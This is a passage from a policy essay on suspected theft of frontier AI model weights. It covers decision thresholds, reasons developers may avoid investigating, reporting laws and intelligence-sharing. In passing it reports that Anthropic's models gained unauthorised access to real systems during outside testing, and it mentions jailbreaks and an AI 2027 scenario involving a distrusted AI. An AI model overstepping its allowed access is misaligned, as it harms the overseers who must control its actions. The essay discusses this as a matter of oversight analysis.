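| 11% | Act | $44 million |
| 33% | Act | $33 million |

Knowing for certain whether the weights were stolen is most valuable at the threshold, where the developer has the most trouble choosing. At a 2.4% chance of theft, the developer would probably wait anyway, so certainty would help only in the rare case that the weights had been stolen.

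Real investigations are much less conclusive. Suppose an investigation would find proof of 40% of thefts and never produce a false alarm. If it found nothing, the probability of theft would fall from 11% to 7%, and the developer would save its money. That investigation is worth about $14 million. An investigation that would find proof of only 10% of thefts is worth nothing for this decision, because the probability would still be just above 10% if it found nothing, and the developer would act either way. The developer might still investigate for other reasons, such as to find the route the thief used.

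Waiting for the result can also reduce how much of the loss the developer averts, because the thief may be using the model in the meantime. If the 40% investigation took so long that the programme then averted only 15% of the loss instead of 25%, its value would fall from $14 million to less than $6 million. A developer can partly avoid this by starting the cheapest protective steps while it investigates.

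### When nobody agrees on the probability

The rule requires a single probability of theft, but the developer's advisers may not agree on one. With a detection probability of 42%, plausible priors gave a probability of theft between 3% and 37%, a range that includes values well below and far above the 10% threshold.

The developer could look for steps that do reasonably well across the whole range. Suppose it could also choose a smaller programme that warns the most likely victims and repairs only the most widely used software. This would cost $10 million and avert 15% of the loss, or $300 million. The table shows each choice's expected gain over waiting, in millions of dollars.

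| Choice | If the probability is 3% | If it is 11% | If it is 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller programme | −1 | 23 | 101 |
| Full programme | −35 | 5 | 135 |

The smaller programme loses almost nothing if the probability is 5% and gains most of the available benefit if it is 15%. The full programme is better only above 20%. Advisers who disagree about which estimate is right can therefore still agree to start the smaller programme now.

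Another approach is to minimise the largest possible regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice the developer could have made had it known the truth. If there was a theft, the regret is $450 million for waiting, $160 million for the smaller programme and zero for the full programme. If there was no theft, it is zero for waiting, $10 million for the smaller programme and $50 million for the full programme. The full programme's largest regret is $50 million, the lowest of the three, so a developer using this approach would choose it.

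An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to estimate the probability of theft. But a developer that followed it would launch the full $50 million programme in response to every rumour, even if everyone agreed that the probability of theft was one in a million.

The developer could instead compare regrets only across the plausible probabilities. The two programmes are then almost tied, with a worst regret of $34 million for the smaller one, at a probability of 37%, and $35 million for the full one, at 3%. If the top of the range were 47%, the full programme would clearly have the lower worst regret. The choice therefore depends on the two most extreme estimates, which are usually the least well supported. Choosing steps that do well across the range also takes judgment, but it doesn't let one adviser's extreme guess decide the outcome.

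The developer should write down in advance what would make it switch to the full programme, such as a credible warning from an intelligence service. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about the thresholds developers set for dangerous abilities. He thinks a company should honour such a threshold even when it believes that crossing it shouldn't count in a particular case, because people rushing to release a product will find reasons to ignore it. He would let a company relax its rules on good evidence, but would require much better evidence if a pending event prompted the change.

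### "It's already gone, so security is pointless"

If a determined state can probably get the weights anyway, and the developer can't recall them afterwards, the developer might do more good by spending its security budget on helping potential victims. There is a good case for this. RAND's top tier of attacker is a state operation comparable to as many as 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. A company that serves millions of customers keeps its weights in many data centres with outside connections, and it would lose most of its income if it cut those connections.

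Guarding a model against a state that already has it achieves nothing, but other thieves may not have it yet. A state that wants secrecy will probably keep its copy to itself, while a criminal group might sell one to anybody. Anthropic's February report distinguishes a thief who keeps a private copy from one who makes an unprotected version widely available. Anthropic expects to notice a release of the second kind and act to shut it down, but that would be very hard if many people had already downloaded the files.

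The developer will also have new models to protect. Anthropic's unreleased internal model, Model 2, appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). A thief who already had Mythos would still gain from stealing Model 2.

The value of better security depends on how much it lowers the chance of the next theft. Suppose that theft would do $2 billion of harm, and that $100 million of extra protection would lower its probability from 60% to 50%. The protection would avert $200 million of harm on average, whatever happened to the previous model. If it lowered the probability only to 58%, it would avert $40 million, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. A past theft is a reason to find out which estimate is closer to the truth, since it may reveal a weakness the developer can fix.

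### "Nothing was found, so nothing happened"

Companies have good reasons to close investigations. Most odd logins have innocent causes, and a security team that treated every unexplained one as a theft would soon have no time for anything else. If competent people have searched for months and found nothing, that is real evidence against a theft. Someone who refuses to accept any clean result repeats the mistake of the analysts who took the failure to find weapons in Iraq as proof that they were well hidden.

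But how much a clean result shows depends on how good the search was. In its February report, Anthropic said its investigators had found no widely effective jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) in the private online spaces they tried to watch. It added that it was hard to say whether there were none or whether the investigators had failed to get into the right spaces. A developer that has found no stolen weights for sale should be equally cautious in interpreting that result.

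The search can also miss a whole part of the company's work. Anthropic's broad security effort in spring 2026 missed the tests that other organisations ran on its models, and the unauthorised access to real systems occurred during those tests. The company generally reviewed only a sample of the test transcripts, and only afterwards.

A developer can decide not to act without believing that nothing happened. In the example above, an investigation that found nothing lowered the probability of theft from 11% to 7%. That is below the 10% threshold for the full programme but above the threshold of about 3% for the smaller one, so the developer should cancel the full programme and carry out the smaller one. If its managers instead record the case as "no theft", they will probably cancel both, and may forget the suspicion when the next sign appears.

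### "They have it, so we must go faster"

If a rival state has a developer's best model, the developer has lost its lead, and the rival can use the model to speed up its own research. The developer can't take the model back, so building a better one looks like the only way to regain the lead. Moving faster would also make the stolen copy obsolete sooner. And if the developer slows down alone, the rival has no reason to do the same.

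A developer that accelerates because its weights may have been stolen is treating a suspicion as a fact. If the probability of theft is 11%, the suspicion is wrong about eight times out of nine. The developer would then have less testing and weaker security because of a theft that never happened, and it may also push its rivals to accelerate.

Even if the theft is certain, going faster helps only if the thief doesn't steal the next model too. Suppose a developer that hurries would have an eight-month lead with its next model, but there is a 50% chance that the thief steals that model and erases the lead. Its expected lead is four months. If it first spends three months on security and lowers the chance of theft to 10%, it has a 90% chance of a five-month lead, so its expected lead is 4.5 months. The security work also makes a hostile state much less likely to get the more dangerous model.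 But if those three months lowered the chance of theft only to 30%, the expected lead would be 3.5 months, and a developer that cared only about its lead should hurry.

Speed can also make theft easier. Anthropic found that its security had trouble keeping up partly because it was adding infrastructure so quickly. It says the world would benefit if the industry adopted, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. According to Axios, however, it was not broadly slowing its own development in August. A company can consistently hold both positions if it is unwilling to slow down alone, but together they show how strong the pressure to keep going is even without a confirmed theft.

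### Reasons not to look

The calculations so far count everyone's losses, but a purely self-interested developer would count only its own. If 10% of the $2 billion loss fell on the developer, it would lose $200 million, and the full programme would avert $50 million of that. The programme costs the same amount, so the developer would gain nothing by acting even if it were certain of a theft. The threat of lawsuits from victims could make the developer count more of their losses, but it could also make the developer reluctant to learn anything that a court might later use against it. Knowledge of a theft can also trigger a duty to report it.

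Investors add to this pressure. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks took up nearly a third of the 335-page filing for the company's stock-market launch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that these include both catastrophic risks to humanity and risks to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. General warnings like these probably do little damage, because companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. An announcement that someone has probably stolen the company's best model would be far more specific, and investors would have to decide what the model was now worth.

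This can discourage a company from investigating. For example, if the prior probability of theft is one in nine, the investigation that finds proof of 40% of thefts has about a 4.4% chance of confirming one. If a confirmed theft would cost the company $1.5 billion in market value and legal claims, the investigation has an expected cost of $67 million, more than four times the $14 million it is worth in helping the company choose the right response. Not knowing is therefore better for the company, though not for its customers or the public.

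Ignoring signs of theft is less attractive if the theft is likely to become public anyway. Suppose half of the thefts that an investigation would have confirmed later become public, and the company then loses twice as much because it ignored the signs. Its expected loss is again $67 million, so it gains nothing by not investigating. But thefts by careful intelligence services are much less likely than that to become public, and they are the ones that most need investigating.

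Individuals as well as companies have reputations to protect. The people best able to investigate a theft are often the ones who built the defences, as with Germany's cipher experts and Enigma, and proof would show that they had failed.

Developers don't always follow these incentives, as Anthropic's candour in its August report shows. But a company that publishes the problems it has found may still avoid looking for others. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not, and thinks it should next time. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents in which its models reached real systems.

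A developer can make theft investigations harder to avoid by scheduling them in advance. If outside investigators search the access records every three months and report directly to the board, no manager has to admit to a suspicion before a search can begin. Employees and investors also can't infer from the start of a search that something has gone wrong.

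## What should governments do about thefts that nobody can confirm?

Governments could make it harder for a developer to avoid learning about a theft, but current reporting laws barely do this. They require a developer to report what it already knows or believes, and two of them apply to stolen weights only after someone has been hurt.

### What the current rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily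 injury". The other kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened or a model that misbehaves. A developer that learned that a government had copied its best model would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until it hurt someone.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same condition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), but its reporting period can start sooner. The Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has. The developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. An earlier Senate text of the bill listed theft of weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of "an increased risk of critical harm". A government's theft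 of a dangerous model could have met that test without any injury.

The European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), doesn't require an injury either. Companies that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved, and to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The code also applies when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a breach. That wording fits a model used to attack a hospital better than a model that may have been stolen, so it is unclear whether a company must report a suspected theft.

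Companies listed on US stock exchanges, which now include Anthropic, must also follow a 2023 rule from the SEC, the stock-market regulator. They have four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, which broadly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The final rule requires them to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, whereas the draft said "as soon as reasonably practicable" (Debevoise, 2023). A company that announces an incident before deciding whether it is material must still make the decision, as an SEC official (2024) explained. Cooley's *SEC adopts comprehensive cybersecurity disclosure requirements* describes a narrow exception for when disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a leading model might well qualify, in which case investors would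 not hear of it within the four days.

| Rule | When stolen weights count | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| RAISE Act | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | Determining that it happened, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
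| EU code | As a serious cybersecurity breach | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 5 days |
| SEC rule | If the theft is material to investors | Deciding that it is material | 4 business days |

### How a duty to report can reward ignorance

An undetected theft triggers none of these deadlines. Suppose two developers each have a 20% chance of having lost their weights, but the first would detect 90% of thefts and the second only 10%. The first then has an 18% chance of having a theft to report, and the second a 2% chance. A regulator that judged them by their reports would wrongly conclude that the second developer was nine times as safe.

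SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that has barely looked for a theft can honestly say it knows of none. A court might decide that such a statement was unreasonable without a proper search, but the law doesn't define a proper search.

The law also has no systematic way to check compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI expects California to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These can expose a theft that a company is hiding, but they are much less useful when the company's own staff don't know about it.

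A government therefore can't take much reassurance from receiving no reports. Suppose a developer would notice 42% of thefts, and 5% of those would lead to an injury that somebody traced to the stolen model. Only about 2% of all thefts would then produce a report under SB 53. A government that put the probability of a theft at 20% would lower it only to 19.7% after receiving no report.

### Reporting suspicions, hunting for intruders and hiring auditors

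Governments could require developers to report suspected thefts, even if no one has been hurt. The law could list specific triggers, such as an unexplained transfer large enough to contain the weights, a warning from an intelligence agency, or a match on a fingerprint test that the developer registered in advance. Listing triggers would make the rule harder to evade, because a company can more easily avoid forming a suspicion than deny that a listed event took place.

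Such reports should be confidential, because a public one could alarm investors and warn the thief. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Developers would also be more willing to report if plaintiffs couldn't use the reports against them. Congress gave operators of critical infrastructure that protection in a 2022 law on incident reporting.

Most reports would be false alarms. If an agency spent $100,000 checking each of 100 reports and only one was about a real theft, the checks would cost $10 million. That would still be worthwhile if finding the theft allowed a response that averted $500 million of harm, as in the earlier example.

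It matters who receives the reports. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and needs specialist expertise to evaluate incidents. It also can't compare a company's suspicion with secret intelligence. If the initial probability of theft is 10%, a strange transfer that is three times as likely after a theft would alone raise it to 25%, and an intercepted remark that is five times as likely would alone raise it to 36%. An agency that has both can put the probability at about 63% if the two are independent, even though the developer and the intelligence agency might each have dismissed their own piece of evidence.

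Required hunts for intruders would address thefts that nobody suspects. A US law passed in 2021 already lets CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, hunt on other federal agencies' networks without giving them notice. Suppose a developer's monitoring catches 35% of thefts, and a yearly hunt finds 20% of those still hidden. Monitoring and three hunts would together find 67% of thefts. If they found nothing, a 20% probability of theft would fall to about 8%, compared with 14% after monitoring alone. The gain would be smaller if the hunters relied on the same incomplete logs as the monitoring.

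Outside audits could test whether the monitoring and the hunts work. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators considered requiring such audits but left them out of the final act. The EU code has a good list of things an auditor could check. Signatories promise to keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, to set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and to install intrusion-detection tools on all networks. But they promise outside validation of their security only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company that is confident in its own experts could skip it, even if those experts are wrong, as the German navy's were when they judged Enigma secure.

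Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made safety promises to the White House in a voluntary accord signed in September 2026. Each will set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to check the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By that date they will also announce how they plan to introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by then to review compliance. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

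The accord may do little about theft. The White House describes the controls as a way "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That goal concerns the models' behavior, and an auditor could check it without opening the access records for the weights. The companies should have auditors review those records and the results of theft drills. Giving auditors internal access would also address Anthropic's complaint that RAND had assessed its security without such access.

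### What an intelligence agency means by "unlikely"

An agency that suspects a theft has to convey how sure it is, and words can do this badly. A 1951 American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, had meant about a 65 percent chance, but a State Department official had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

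US agencies now follow a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ties each phrase to a range.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These ranges are too wide for some decisions about theft. A developer that should act above 10% can't tell from "very unlikely" whether the agency means 6% or 19%. Many managers would also take "very unlikely" as permission to do nothing. An agency that knows the developer's threshold could tell the developer whether the estimate is above or below it.

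Analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality and quantity of the information behind it. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability phrase in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Suppose an agency judges a theft unlikely, at about 30%. If its confidence is high, further investigation probably won't change the figure much. If its confidence is low, one good source could change it a lot, so looking for that source is more worthwhile. Analysts can have high confidence and still be wrong, as they were in the 2002 estimate that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes.

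An intelligence agency can often share a useful warning without the secrets behind it. American intelligence reports sometimes have a "tear line", below which the author repeats the main points without revealing the source. For a developer, that part might contain the address of a server that hackers use, or a judgment of how highly a foreign intelligence service prioritizes the developer's models. That judgment would help the developer choose a security level and a prior probability of theft, even if the agency knew of no particular operation.

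Agencies may still keep quiet to protect a source, as they did with Venona. US agencies already have a duty to warn people if they learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, with exceptions that protect sources. A similar duty for stolen weights could help by requiring an agency to consider warning the developer each time it learns of a theft, and to record its reasons if it decides not to warn.

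Governments can also help developers protect themselves before anyone confirms a theft. RAND finds that some of the measures needed to protect know-how from the most capable states might require government support and years of preparation, so waiting for proof would delay that protection.

### How a suspicion changes the race

A suspected theft makes a country less sure of its lead. Suppose American officials believe that their best model is eight months ahead of China's, but think there is a 20% chance that China has stolen it, which would cut the lead to two months. The expected lead is 6.8 months, but the real lead is either eight or two, so officials need a plan that would be tolerable in both cases.

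Governments that cannot confirm a theft may plan only for the worse possibility, that it happened. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians feared a "missile gap", believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States expanded its own missile programme, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful in place, fewer than the United States. A government that speeds up AI development over an unconfirmed theft could likewise push a rival into a faster race when no theft had occurred.

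*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, describes the pressure that follows a confirmed theft. An AI system monitoring network traffic detects China copying the leading American model, and the signs clearly point to a state operation. The president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little damage because China has isolated its computers, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Months later, the United States is about two months ahead. In one of the two endings, officials fear losing that lead, so they keep using an AI system that they have good reason to distrust.

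A physicist who writes as titotal argued in 2025 that the model behind the scenario's dates had little empirical support. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that the scenario underestimates how much AI could help defenders, including in cybersecurity. Both objections weaken it as a forecast, but officials could still feel the same pressure on different dates. Its main limitation for undetected theft is that the American officials know what happened, so they never have to decide whether to retaliate on a probability of 11% or 37%.

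### Deterring a thief who may never be caught

To deter another state from stealing a model, a government has to make that state expect to lose more than it would gain. If the model is worth 100 units to the thief and the chance of punishment is 5%, the thief has to lose more than 2,000 units when punished. If better detection raises the chance to 40%, the loss only has to be more than 250 units. Threats of enormous punishment are also hard to believe when the evidence will probably be thin.

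Punishing states on weak suspicion is a poor way to deter theft, because a state that expects to be blamed whether or not it steals has little reason not to. Suppose a theft is worth 100 units to the thief, and a government would punish 40% of thieves but also 30% of innocent states. Stealing then raises a state's chance of punishment by only 10 percentage points, so the punishment has to exceed 1,000 units to deter the theft.

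Models may also be growing more valuable to thieves. According to Mehta, US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both developed software that can break certain encryption standards. The White House maintains that the companies' recent discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat", but a foreign intelligence service would want such tools even if they worked against only a few systems.

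*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes another kind of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. No state would make the attempt, because it would expect this response. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because their AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

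MAIM depends on states knowing what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state might miss a rival's progress, or attack over a danger that isn't there. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in 2025. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss, while under MAIM a state would have to strike first, based on its own assessment of a secret project.

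Stolen weights make that problem worse. To train a powerful model, a state needs a large project, which its rivals might detect and disrupt. A thief starts with a finished model, can run it in ordinary data centres, and can keep spare copies on a few drives. Sabotage could slow the thief's later research, but it couldn't reliably remove the model. MAIM also gives each side a reason to keep spying on the other's developers, and an intruder monitoring a project may be able to copy its weights too.

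### Accusing the wrong country

A government can be right about a leak and still do serious harm by blaming the wrong person. After American officials learned that China had information about the W-88 warhead, investigators concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret data. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and the judge apologised to him.

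Thieves can also plant evidence. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Someone who stole a model could leave similar clues to shift blame to a country already under suspicion.

Silence has costs as well. The developer may leave open the route the thief used, and possible victims get no warning. But a government has choices between silence and a public accusation. If a step would bring a benefit B when the suspicion is right and do harm H when it is wrong, it is worth taking once the probability exceeds H / (H + B). With invented values, the thresholds differ greatly:

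| Step | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the developer privately | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Raise it privately with the suspected state | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Accuse the state publicly | 100 | 300 | 75% |

A government that thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's weights were stolen should warn the developer without accusing anyone. The American advisory on distillation is a poor model for theft cases because developers had account records to support their claims about distillation, but would often have no similar records of a weight theft.

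China also fears American AI, which affects how it would receive an accusation of theft. In September 2026 its intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). An intelligence service with that fear has a defensive motive to steal such a model, to study the attacks it expects. This is a reason to take the risk of theft seriously, but it isn't evidence that China has stolen one. Because of the same fear, Chinese officials might also take an unproven accusation as a pretext for American cyberattacks, and prepare for them.

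After a summit that month, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel is unlikely to settle whether China has stolen an American model, because China could deny it either way and a detailed question could expose an American source. It would be more useful if a criminal group obtained a leading model's weights. Both governments would then have networks to protect, and either could warn the other without admitting to a theft of its own.
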